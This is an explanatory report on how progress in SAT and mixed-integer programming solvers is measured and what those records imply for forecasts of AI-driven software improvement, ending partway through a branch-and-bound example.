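# What Progress in Solvers and Search Algorithms Implies for AI-Driven Software Improvement

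## How algorithmic progress is measured, and why AI forecasters use it

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computing needed to solve the same problem, achieved through better methods or code. Hardware progress is a reduction in running time from running the same program on a faster computer. Both have been rapid for solvers, the programs that businesses and engineers use to search for the best timetable, production plan or delivery route among too many possibilities to list. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, defines a solver as a set of efficient tools for finding optimal or near-optimal solutions to a mathematical model. Solvers have an unusually long record of software improvement because old versions of many of them survive and researchers have run them on shared test problems since the early 1990s.

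AI forecasters study the record because AI systems are software too. If AI systems take over the research that improves them, the pace of improvement will depend on how much better software gets for each unit of research, and few other fields have decades of measurements that bear on this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which measures how fast language models were improving, cites the work on solvers as its precedent.

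### Routes, instances and benchmarks

A delivery van with 20 stops can make them in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. A computer that checked a billion orders every second would need 77 years to try them all. A solver avoids nearly all of that work by proving that whole groups of routes cannot beat the best route found so far, then discarding them without checking each one. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), problems of this type, including vehicle routing, have become solvable at sizes that matter to industry.

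An instance is one concrete problem, such as Tuesday's 20 addresses. Route planning in general is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps below some fixed power of the instance's size. This limit concerns the worst cases. A route with 500 stops may be easy to plan, while one with 60 may be too hard for every solver on the market. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021), a guide to testing solvers, goes as far as to call size uncorrelated with difficulty in optimization, and holds that there is no practical way to measure the difficulty of NP-hard problems in advance.

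Researchers compare solvers by running them on a benchmark, a fixed collection of chosen instances. *Anytime and Exact Search for Planning Problems* (Solnon, 2025) compares route planners on classical collections and on a new one that deliberately includes hard instances. The annual SAT Competition tests solvers for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. One edition used 400 instances, of which 184 were new. Each team has to submit 20 new instances, and at least ten of them must take MiniSat, a well-known older solver, more than a minute but be solvable by the team's own entry within an hour. Because new instances are added and the upper limit on difficulty depends on the teams' current solvers, the benchmark changes as solvers improve.

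### Why a speedup has no single value

Suppose an old method needs 1.5^n steps on an instance of size n and a new method needs 1.3^n. How much faster is the new one?

| Size n | Old method, 1.5^n steps | New method, 1.3^n steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 14 | 4 |
| 50 | 640 million | 500,000 | about 1,300 |
| 100 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^11 | about 1.6 million |

All three answers are right, and so is a fourth: for any fixed number of steps, the new method handles instances about 55 percent larger than the old one does. The same improvement is exponential in one unit and constant in another. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) gives an example from chess. When a program's speed doubles repeatedly, the number of positions it examines grows exponentially, its rating grows linearly, and its search depth grows only logarithmically. The choice of unit alone can determine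 whether progress appears to be speeding up or slowing down.

In real solvers, too, harder instances tend to gain more, though not according to such simple formulas. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test of CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILP). These are optimization problems with linear constraints in which some variables, such as the number of vans, must be whole numbers. From the 1997 version to the 2002 version, the average speedup was about 12 times over all 758 instances and 528 times over those that had taken the older version more than 27 hours. Some of that gap is probably an artefact of how the slow instances were chosen. MILP running times can vary widely after changes as trivial as reordering the constraints, so instances selected because the old version was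 slow will include some that were slow only by chance.

The time limit matters even more. Suppose the new program solves an instance in ten seconds, and the old program never finishes, so the tester stops it and records the time limit as its running time. The speedup is 360 if the limit is an hour and 8,640 if it is a day. Many contests also add a penalty for failure. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page sets a limit of 5,000 seconds and ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved instance counted as twice the limit, or 10,000 seconds.

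Koch and colleagues tested how much these conventions can change a result. They compared MILP solvers from around 2001 with solvers from around 2020 on the same modern computer and 240 instances, varying only the time limit and the penalty. The speedups were as follows.

| Time limit | Unsolved instance counted at the limit | At 10 times the limit | At 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
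| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

The figures in the table can get so high because the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 instances even with a full day. Koch and colleagues prefer to report two separate figures rather than choose one from the table. The first is the speedup on instances that both generations solve, and the second is the share of instances that only the new generation solves. The second can't be converted into the first, and they regard solving those additional instances as the greater achievement.

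A time limit with no penalty for unfinished runs understates progress instead. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) discusses a 21-year series of commercial solvers and notes that the maximum search time would have cut off the early, weak versions most often. Those runs were counted as finished, which made the early versions look better than they were. The paper also mentions that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and had a reason to want large numbers.

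Measured progress also depends on how running times are averaged. Suppose program A takes half as long as program B on one instance and twice as long on another. The ratios of A's time to B's are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. Swapping A and B gives the same mean, so each program appears 25 percent slower than the other. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026), a study of the speed of software repairs, uses this example to argue for the geometric mean, the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1 in both directions. Adding up total running times avoids the paradox, but solving times in the SAT contests that Grace examined spanned about six orders of magnitude, so a total would have reflected almost nothing but the few slowest instances. Grace instead gave each instance the same weight by setting its earlier time to one unit, but noted that this puts too much weight on instances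 that earlier solvers solved quickly, and so understates progress.

Even "finished" has several meanings. A delivery firm might want a provably best route, a route within one percent of the best, or any route that gets the parcels delivered by noon, and a new solver can be much better at finding one of these and no better at another. All this helps explain why published figures are imprecise. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that MILP solving has improved by a factor of between a thousand and a million since the early 2000s, including hardware gains.

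### Separating hardware from algorithms

To separate the effects of better methods and better machines, a tester needs an old and a new program, and an old and a new computer. Running the new program on the old computer shows what better methods would have achieved alone, while running the old program on the new computer shows this for better machines. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared these two combinations directly, and this report calls any test of that design a time-leap experiment.

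The tester can measure the gain from the new program on either computer, and the two measurements can differ even if the program's speedup on any given instance is the same on both. In the earlier example, the old program needs 1.5^n steps and the new one needs 1.3^n. If the old program on the old computer can handle instances up to n = 50 in a day, it can reach 67 on a computer 1,000 times faster. The new program can reach 77 on the old computer and 104 on the faster one. It therefore adds 27 to the instance size on the old computer and 37 on the faster one. About nine units of the combined gain require both the new program and the faster computer, so a statement such as "algorithms account for half of progress" has no exact meaning when progress means the size of instance a solver can handle.

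Software is also written for the computers of its time, so the choice of test machine can change which solver looks best. Software from around 2000 assumes a single processor core and a few gigabytes of memory at most, and gains almost nothing from the extra cores of a modern chip. Current software relies on large memories and may not start at all on a machine from 1999. In tests by Fichte and colleagues on a 2019 computer, MapleSat19, the winner of that year's SAT Race, solved 195 of 200 instances, ahead of its contemporary CaDiCaL with 190 and the slightly older Glucose with 188. On a 1999 computer the order reversed, with Glucose solving 106, CaDiCaL 98 and MapleSat19 77. They had no firm explanation but suspected heavy tuning toward modern hardware.

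The result here also depends on the scoring method. A team of solvers can be judged by its average member or by its "virtual best", an imaginary solver that uses the team's fastest member for each instance. In the same experiment, the new programs on the old computer won when judged by the average member but only tied when judged by the virtual best.

### Grace's survey of six domains

Most later discussion of algorithmic progress among AI forecasters goes back to Katja Grace's 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Grace gathered whatever records were easy to find in six areas: SAT, game playing, factoring of large integers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes MILP) and machine learning. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware,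 and that they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. The percentages are most naturally read in doublings, so that for every ten doublings of performance from hardware, better methods added another five to ten.

The evidence for that range is uneven. Chess, Go and the physics simulations fit it best, since hardware seemed to explain about half of the improvement in each, though Grace called the chess estimates very noisy. In factoring, the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, and the share due to hardware was unclear. SAT solvers in competitions had improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. If computers double in speed every two years, that is between a seventh and two fifths of the hardware rate, well below the range. Some MILP solvers had doubled in speed every year, twice the hardware rate. The range of 50 to 100 percent is thus a judgement about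 scattered cases rather than a measured average. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence".

Grace acknowledged selection bias in the evidence. People write about the algorithms that have improved most, and the physics and MILP examples had attracted attention partly because they had improved so much. The same bias appeared within SAT, where retrospective surveys, using problems chosen after the fact, found much faster progress than the competitions did. Grace advised giving more weight to tests planned before anyone knew the results, and expected progress on well-defined measures to overstate progress on the vaguer qualities people care about.

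The survey aimed to learn something about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably double in quality every six months to five years, such an explosion might take about that long. But past rates came from a limited number of human researchers, and AI researchers could be far more productive and more numerous. Forecasters therefore need to know how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces. Grace had data almost entirely on the improvement, because nobody had kept good records of the effort.

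### The Jones law and the feedback condition

The usual way to write down the missing relation comes from economics. Charles Jones proposed it in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of an economy, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

- A is software efficiency: how little computing a program needs for a fixed result, relative to an earlier program. If A doubles, the same result takes half the computing.
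- t is time, and (1/A) dA/dt is the proportional growth rate of A, for example 0.2 for growth of 20 percent a year.
- I is the research input, such as the number of researchers or of experiments.
- λ describes how well research effort adds up at any one moment. With λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ below 1 they get in one another's way or duplicate work.
- β describes how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. With β above zero, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.
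- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Suppose research input and efficiency each grow at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so on the right side the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in I^λ. This happens when β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of I. The growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input is therefore λ/β, which economists call the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2 and research input grows by 5 percent a year, efficiency grows by 10 percent a year in the long run.

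With human researchers, I depends on budgets and universities. Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If their software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as much AI research labour, so I rises in proportion to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* writes this as I = cA, where c is the stock of computing. Put that into the law and it becomes

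(1/A) dA/dt = θ c^λ A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. For positive β, the condition λ > β is the same as r > 1. Epoch AI calls the two outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", names it borrows from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

Under this formula, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes 2^(−(λ − β)) times as long as the one before. With λ − β = 0.25, that factor is 0.84. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about 10 and the third about 8.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over six years. No real system does that, so the equation is a guide only until something outside it, such as a physical limit on efficiency, limits growth. With λ − β = −0.1, the factor is 1.07. If the first doubling again takes 12 months, the second takes nearly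 13 and the eleventh takes 24.

The pace of improvement changes gradually across the threshold at r = 1. Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take 5.2 years in the accelerating example, ten years at exactly r = 1, and 13.9 years in the slowing example. A "fizzle" just below the threshold can still bring a very large improvement, and it never reaches a ceiling in this model. The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β and on how long the first doubling takes, neither of which r determines.

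The threshold for r depends on the model. When Erdil and colleagues embed the same law in a model of a whole economy, where research input grows with the stock of capital, growth accelerates once r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1, which is easier to meet than r exceeding 1 on its own. The version with fixed computing assumes that research needs only thinking, and Epoch AI warns that it overstates the case for acceleration if progress also depends on experiments whose computing needs do not fall. The fixed-computing version also requires A to be the efficiency with which AI systems run, but some of the records that forecasters use instead measure the computing or data needed to train a system.

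The choices made in measuring a speedup directly affect estimates of r. Koch and colleagues' lowest figure for MILP, a 37-fold speedup over about twenty years, means that efficiency doubled every 3.8 years. Their highest, 8,125-fold, means that it doubled every 1.5 years. A forecaster who estimated r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort would get an answer two and a half times as high from the second figure as from the first, even though the solvers, instances and number of researchers were the same.

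## Satisfiability solvers

A SAT solver either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. Engineers use them to verify chips and software. Mathematicians have used them to settle open problems, in one case with a machine-checkable proof of 200 terabytes, according to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023), a survey of the field. The uses are so varied because any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check can be written as a SAT formula of manageable size.

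### How a solver searches

Suppose a shop manager is planning Saturday's shift for Ana, Bo, Carl and Dee. The variable a stands for "Ana works", b for "Bo works", and so on. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

| Rule | Clause |
|---|---|
| If Ana and Carl both work, Dee must work too | ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d |
| Ana, Carl and Dee cannot all work | ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d |
| Bo or Carl must work | b ∨ c |

Each clause is a list of alternatives, called literals, at least one of which must be true. The formula is true when every clause is true. Four variables allow 16 combinations of values, and each extra variable doubles that number. By around 2000, industrial formulas had tens of thousands of variables.

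Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). On the shop's formula it could run like this:

1. **Decide.** Nothing is forced yet, so the solver guesses that a is true, then that b is true, then that c is true.
2. **Propagate.** With a and c both true, only d can make the first clause true, so the solver sets d to true.
3. **Reach a conflict.** Every literal in the second clause is now false.
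4. **Learn a clause.** The second clause failed because a, c and d were all true, and d was true only because a and c were. So a and c can never be true together, and the solver adds the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c to the formula. Bo's shift had nothing to do with it.
5. **Jump back.** The solver returns to the earliest point at which the new clause forces something, which is just after the guess about Ana. It drops the guesses about Bo and Carl in one step. The new clause now makes c false, and the third clause then makes b true.

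Ana and Bo work, Carl stays at home, and Dee can do either. If a conflict arises when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution.

The main method of the early 1990s, DPLL, also guessed and propagated, but after a conflict it only reversed the latest guess and learned nothing. That would work just as well for four people, though a large formula may have a hundred unrelated guesses between Ana's and Carl's. DPLL can then run into the same clash again under many different settings of those guesses, whereas a learned clause rules it out under all of them.

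Clause learning can greatly reduce the running time on a single instance. Grace reproduces running times compiled by João Marques-Silva, co-creator of Grasp, the solver that introduced CDCL in 1996. Posit, a DPLL solver from 1994, took 311 seconds on one instance, and Grasp took 0.02 seconds. Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate fast progress, yet no solver up to 2008 solved one of them, c6288, within the half-hour limit.

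Donald Knuth wrote a DPLL solver and a CDCL solver in the same plain style, without hardware tricks, so they allow a cleaner comparison. When Fichte and colleagues ran both on 200 instances on a 2019 computer, the DPLL solver solved 4 and the CDCL solver solved 98.

### What later techniques added

Propagation is the step that solvers repeat most, and early solvers spent much of that time checking clauses that could not yet force a value. Chaff, a solver from 2001, introduced *watched literals*. A clause with 50 literals forces nothing while at least two of them are not false, so Chaff watches two literals per clause and checks the rest only when one of those two becomes false. The watches need no repair when the solver undoes its guesses, so jumping back takes almost no work. To choose a guess, solvers of Grasp's time looked for the one that would satisfy the most clauses, which was slow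 to compute. Chaff instead favoured variables that had appeared in recent conflicts.

*Restarts* deal with bad early guesses. Every so often the solver drops all its guesses and begins again, keeping the clauses it has learned. Rsat, the winner of the 2007 SAT Competition, restarted very often and saved the last value of each variable, so a restart did not throw away a nearly complete solution.

Learned clauses fill memory and slow propagation as they accumulate, so solvers must discard some of them (*clause deletion*). It is hard to predict which clauses will be useful later. Glucose, which won in 2011 and 2012, scores each clause by how many separate guesses its literals trace back to and deletes clauses with high scores.

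*Preprocessing* simplifies the formula before the search begins. In the shop example, the first two clauses differ only in d and ¬d, so a preprocessor can merge them into ¬a ∨ ¬c and remove Dee from the formula. The solver had to learn that clause from a conflict, but the preprocessor finds it without any search. SatELite made the technique standard in 2005, and from 2009 solvers also simplified the formula during the search.

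The value of a technique depends on what it is combined with. In the test of Knuth's solvers, preprocessing increased the number of instances solved from 4 to 45 for the DPLL solver, but only from 98 to 104 for the CDCL solver.

### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's 2020 experiment compared the contribution of such methods with that of faster computers. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 Xeon running at 3 GHz. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 instances. Fichte and colleagues reported these numbers of solved instances:

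| Solver | 1999 Pentium III | 2019 Xeon |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 instances, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

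Grasp's row looks odd because twenty years of hardware progress let it solve only three more instances. This may be partly because some of its answers were wrong, and the experiment had not checked them. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) describe a formula that has no solution but that both Grasp and zChaff reported as satisfiable, zChaff within a tenth of a second and without making a guess. When they restored old solvers for their own tests, they traced wrong answers to fixed size limits in the code that reads the formula and, in zChaff, to code unsuited to 64-bit machines. They called the experiment "bogus" and argued that correcting it would make the new solvers on the old computer look much better.

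Fichte and colleagues did check the answers in an extended version, last updated in 2021, which also replaced Grasp and zChaff with two solvers from 2003, Jerusat and Forklift. The new solvers solved 105, 100 and 72 instances on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 71, 96 and 105 on the new one. The averages are:

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 2003 | 41 | 91 |
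| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 92 | 186 |

The new solvers' lead therefore almost vanished, contrary to what Biere and colleagues expected, though partly because the old solvers were changed. Forklift, with 105, did better than any member of the original old team. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* cites the experiment as showing that algorithmic progress "dominates", but the corrected numbers show a tie. Software did improve slightly faster per year, because the solvers are 13 to 16 years apart and the computers 20.

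New software alone added 51 instances and a new computer alone added about 49, but together they added 145. Nearly a third of the combined gain therefore required both, the same interaction as in the earlier example with 1.5^n and 1.3^n steps.

The choice of instances could have biased the result in either direction. They came from the 2009 SAT Competition and the 2012 SAT Challenge, through a collection that developers have widely used for tuning. This favours the solvers from 2016 and 2019, which were developed through years of testing on instances like these, over those from 2003 and earlier, which came too early for that. On the other hand, Fichte and colleagues left out the most recent instances because many were too large for the old computer. The new solvers on the new computer already solved more than 90 percent of the set, which left little room to measure any further advantage.

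The experiment also left out much of the improvement in hardware. It used single-core solvers and limited the new computer to 512 megabytes of its 128 gigabytes of memory. A trial with a gigabyte changed little for the solvers tested, but larger instances would need far more. Because the result is a count of instances solved within 15 minutes at two points in time, it doesn't give a speedup or show whether progress between those points was steady.

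### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues covered the years in between. They collected competition winners going back to 1992 and a few other historically important solvers, repaired the code where necessary, and ran everything on identical computers from 2016 with a limit of 5,000 seconds per instance. No two solvers contradicted each other on any instance. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), a talk on the same project, lists how many instances each solver solved. The table shows a selection of these counts for two competition years.

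| Solver | Main novelty | 2011 set (300 instances) | 2022 set (400 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm1 (1992) | better guesses in DPLL | 19 | 14 |
| Grasp (1997 version) | clause learning | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | watched literals | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | focus on recent learned clauses | 125 | 77 |
| SatELite with MiniSat (2005) | preprocessing | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | preprocessing built in | 193 | 190 |
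| Glucose (2012) | scoring of learned clauses | 213 | 201 |
| Lingeling (2014) | more simplification during search | 203 | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | separate modes for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas | 217 | 237 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | filtering out duplicate learned clauses | 235 | 245 |
| Kissat (2020) | local search, tighter scheduling | 242 | 276 |
| Kissat-MAB-HyWalk (2022) | random walks | 249 | 281 |

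Biere and colleagues had in mind a claim made by both Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, the creators of Grasp, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in close to two decades. That claim is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows that the 2008 solver failed on 210 instances in the 2022 set, while the 2022 solver failed on 119.

It is less clear how much faster that makes solvers. Adding 10,000 seconds per failure to the published solving times gives PAR-2 scores of about 6,800 seconds for SatELite with MiniSat and 3,600 for the 2022 winner. The scores differ by a factor of 1.9 over 17 years, or under 4 percent a year, but this is a very poor measure of speed on the instances solved, because more than four fifths of the 2022 winner's score consists of penalties for the instances it failed on.

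Biere and colleagues describe the yearly improvement as "mostly rather slow", with jumps every three to five years. The number of instances in the 2022 set that winning solvers solved rose by 71 between 2003 and 2005, by 15 between 2008 and 2014, by 32 between 2014 and 2016, and by 31 between 2019 and 2020. Biere and colleagues attribute the early jump to preprocessing and the later ones to a combination of techniques, including local search and more aggressive simplification.

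The jumps look smaller once solvers that did not win are included. The 2005 version of MiniSat solved 135 instances of the 2022 set without SatELite and 148 with it. On the 2021 set it did better without SatELite, solving 141 instances instead of 118. Much of the improvement after BerkMin thus seems to have come from MiniSat itself, which shortened learned clauses and had very efficient code. CaDiCaL, the runner-up in 2019, solved 266 instances of the 2022 set. Kissat, the following year's winner, solved 31 more than the 2019 winner but only 10 more than CaDiCaL, the best solver available before it. Ideas often existed for a year or more before a winning solver used them. The state of the art therefore improved more smoothly than the list of winners suggests, though progress was still exceptionally fast between about 2001 and 2008.

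Whether progress has slowed since that burst depends on the instances. The next table gives the average number of additional instances solved per year from Grasp to MiniSat in 2008 and from MiniSat to the 2022 winner.

| Competition set | 1997–2008 | 2008–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| 2019 | 16.0 | 5.6 |
| 2020 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 2021 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| 2022 | 16.6 | 6.5 |

Progress slowed by half or more on four of the sets and sped up on the 2020 set. The slowdown is partly due to how progress is measured, because the remaining instances are the hard ones. On the 2022 set, the number of unsolved instances shrank by 5.5 percent a year before 2008 and by about 4 percent a year afterwards, a much milder slowdown.

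The table may also overstate the progress of recent solvers. Biere wrote several of the winners, including Kissat, and all four authors have taken part in the SAT Competition or organised it, a conflict of interest they acknowledge. Developers test new ideas on past competition instances, so a solver from 2022 has an advantage on the 2021 set. If the current limit on new instances that are easy for MiniSat also applied to the sets from 2019 on, those sets make later solvers look better by comparison. The 2011 set should be less affected by these problems, and it shows the sharpest slowdown in progress, although recent solvers are also closer to solving all of it. Still, newer solvers generally beat older ones on every set, including the one from 2002, so tuning to recent instances cannot explain the whole improvement.

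Competition organisers share some of these worries. *Competitions and Empirical Evaluations in Automated Reasoning*, by Fichte, Järvisalo and colleagues, reports on an October 2025 seminar. Panellists there warned that benchmark sets often come from areas where current tools already do well, that a different mix of instances can change the ranking, and that reusing instances encourages developers to overfit to them.

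Progress outside the competitions seems patchier. *The SAT Museum* mentions work by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, who tested competition winners from 2016 to 2020 inside programs that repeatedly call a SAT solver on slightly changed formulas. On optimization problems solved this way, the winners beat MiniSat on only two families of instances.

### Grace's yearly rates

Grace's survey is the best-known source for a yearly speed figure. Its headline estimate is that solvers get 5 to 15 percent faster each year, a rate at which speed doubles every 5 to 14 years. The survey's detailed results show faster improvement. Grace compared the fastest time by any solver in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 competitions on each of 189 industrial and handcrafted instances that were reused from one competition to the next.

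| Period | Yearly reduction in running time | Implied doubling time for speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | 13% | 4.8 years |
| 2009–2011 | 36% | 1.6 years |
| Both | 19% | 3.2 years |

The contest used the same computers in 2007 and 2009, but in 2011 it switched to computers with newer processors and 16 times as much memory. Grace thought the change was too small to explain the difference between the two periods. But three contests are too few to show whether progress accelerated or one interval was unusually good. Improvement also varied widely between instances, and a few took two to ten times longer in the later contest.

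Solver performance improved by 9 percent a year on instances that had first taken under a second, and by 24 percent a year on those that had first taken over 100 seconds. A single rate for SAT therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard instances. Grace's averages also leave out instances that went from unsolved to solved, which could have shown the largest gains.

Grace also looked for signs that developers had tuned their solvers to known instances. Random formulas are new in every contest, so developers cannot prepare for particular ones. Grace judged that progress was faster on these than on industrial and handcrafted instances. This is only weak evidence against heavy overfitting, since random formulas reward different techniques.

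### From 2023 to the 2026 competition

After 2022, the evidence on solver progress comes mainly from the annual competitions. Their results show which solvers won but not how much faster solvers became, because the instances change every year and the computers sometimes change too. In 2025, the organisers moved the main track from machines with 128 gigabytes of memory to machines with 30, and several runs crashed.

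SBVA-CaDiCaL, which introduces extra variables to shorten the formula, won in 2023 by tiny margins. On satisfiable instances, it solved 123 and the next two solvers solved 122 each, according to the SAT Competition results. A new version of Kissat then took all three gold medals in the main track in 2024. University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a page by the group that develops Kissat, describes the runners-up as far behind, even though they were descended from earlier Kissat versions.

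*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB won by solving 327 of 400 instances, ahead of standard Kissat with 321. Its advantage came from satisfiable instances, where it solved 173 to standard Kissat's 163. It solved 154 unsatisfiable instances, fewer than CaDiCaL's 161. Twelve of the 22 solvers in the organisers' overall chart had "Kissat" in their names. Because the code is open source, a team can add one idea to the best existing solver instead of writing its own. As a result, many entries explore small variations on a single program, and more recently some teams have had language models write the variations.

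The winner of the 2026 main track, satsuma-iter+kissat, combines Kissat with Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking tool. If the shop also employs ten interchangeable trainees, each dead end involving them can have up to 3.6 million versions, one for each way of swapping their names, and a plain CDCL solver may have to refute many of these separately. Satsuma detects variables that can be swapped without changing the formula and adds clauses, such as "trainee 2 works only if trainee 1 does", that rule out the redundant versions. On some formulas, this gets around a proven limit on plain CDCL. A solver that combined Satsuma with Kissat also entered in 2025 but did not reach the top three, so a better implementation, the choice of instances, or both probably contributed to the 2026 win.

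Symmetry breaking has to meet a proof requirement that did not exist in Grasp's time. Solvers in the main track must now output a proof whenever they report that a formula has no solution, and the instance counts as solved only if an independent program can check the proof in time. Wrong answers like those that distorted the first time-leap experiment would now disqualify a solver, an improvement in reliability that the speed figures do not measure.

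Three results from 2026 indicate roughly how much extra hardware can help today's solvers. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a news post by a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the winners' scores. The group's own solver, Mallob, which also used Satsuma, won the parallel and cloud categories.

| Track | Cores | Time limit | Total core-seconds allowed | Instances solved |
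|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The cloud entry used 32 times the computing of the main track but solved only 25 more instances. A single core 32 times faster would probably have solved more, because parallel cores duplicate some of each other's work and must exchange learned clauses. Even so, the gain is smaller than the 2022 winner's gain over the 2016 winner, which was 44 instances on the 2022 set, on the same computer and with no extra time.

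## Linear and integer programming

While a SAT solver looks for any combination of values that satisfies a formula, a linear programming (LP) solver looks for the best plan within a set of limits. For example, it can look for the most profitable production plan for a month. Airlines, refineries and power companies rely on LP solvers. Solver developers have kept many customers' models, so much of the evidence on progress comes from problems that customers needed to solve.

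### A small production problem

A workshop makes tables and cabinets.

| | One table | One cabinet | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpentry | 6 days | 4 days | 24 days |
| Painting | 1 day | 2 days | 6 days |
| Profit | $500 | $400 | |

Let x be the number of tables and y the number of cabinets. The LP maximises 500x + 400y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, and x, y ≥ 0. It is linear because the objective and constraints only multiply variables by constants and add the results.

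The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, for a profit of $2,100. If only whole pieces can be sold, x and y must be whole numbers and the LP becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Rounding down to 1 cabinet gives $1,900, and rounding up to 2 would take 26 days of carpentry, more than are available. Rounding misses the best whole-number plan, which is 4 tables and no cabinets, for $2,000. LP solvers can find an optimum in polynomial time, but MILP is NP-hard.

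### Simplex and interior-point methods

The feasible plans for the workshop form a four-sided region on a graph of x against y, and one of its corners is always an optimal plan. The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner. It could start at no production, move along an edge to four tables ($2,000), and then to 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets ($2,100). It stops there because the next corner, three cabinets, is worth only $1,200. Stopping is safe because the region has no dents, so a corner that beats its neighbours beats every other plan.

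An LP with thousands of variables can have an enormous number of corners, and in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed LPs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many steps. It takes far fewer on typical LPs. *Interior-point methods*, also called barrier methods, became practical after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. They move through the middle of the region, using a penalty that keeps the plan away from the edges and weakens as the search goes on. They take few steps, but each one requires solving a large system of equations.

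The *dual simplex method* starts with a plan that breaks some limits but scores at least as well as any plan that meets them all, then repairs the violations. It is useful for re-solving an LP after adding a limit, because the old optimum is usually only slightly wrong.

The choice of method can matter more than a decade of faster computers. *Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) describes an airline model with 4,420 constraints that CPLEX could not solve in seven hours on a Cray supercomputer in 1987. A later version of CPLEX took the following times on a single workstation.

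| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Original simplex | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, standard rule for choosing the next step | 2,440 |
| Interior-point | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, "steepest edge" rule | 273 |

### Branch and bound, cuts and presolve

MILP solvers use LP to rule out plans in bulk, a method called *branch and bound*. For the workshop it goes like this:

1. **Relax.** The solver ignores the whole-number rule and gets 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets. No whole-number plan can earn more than $2,100.
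2. **Branch.** Every whole-number plan has either at most one cabinet or at least two, so the solver treats these as separate LPs.
3. **Find a candidate.** With at least two cabinets, the best plan is two of each, for $1,800.
4. **Compare bounds.** With at most one cabinet, the LP gives 3⅓ tables and one cabinet, for $2,067. That could still beat $1,800, so the solver branches again. At most three tables gives $1,900, and at least four gives $2,000.
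5. **Stop.** No branch remains that could beat $2,000.

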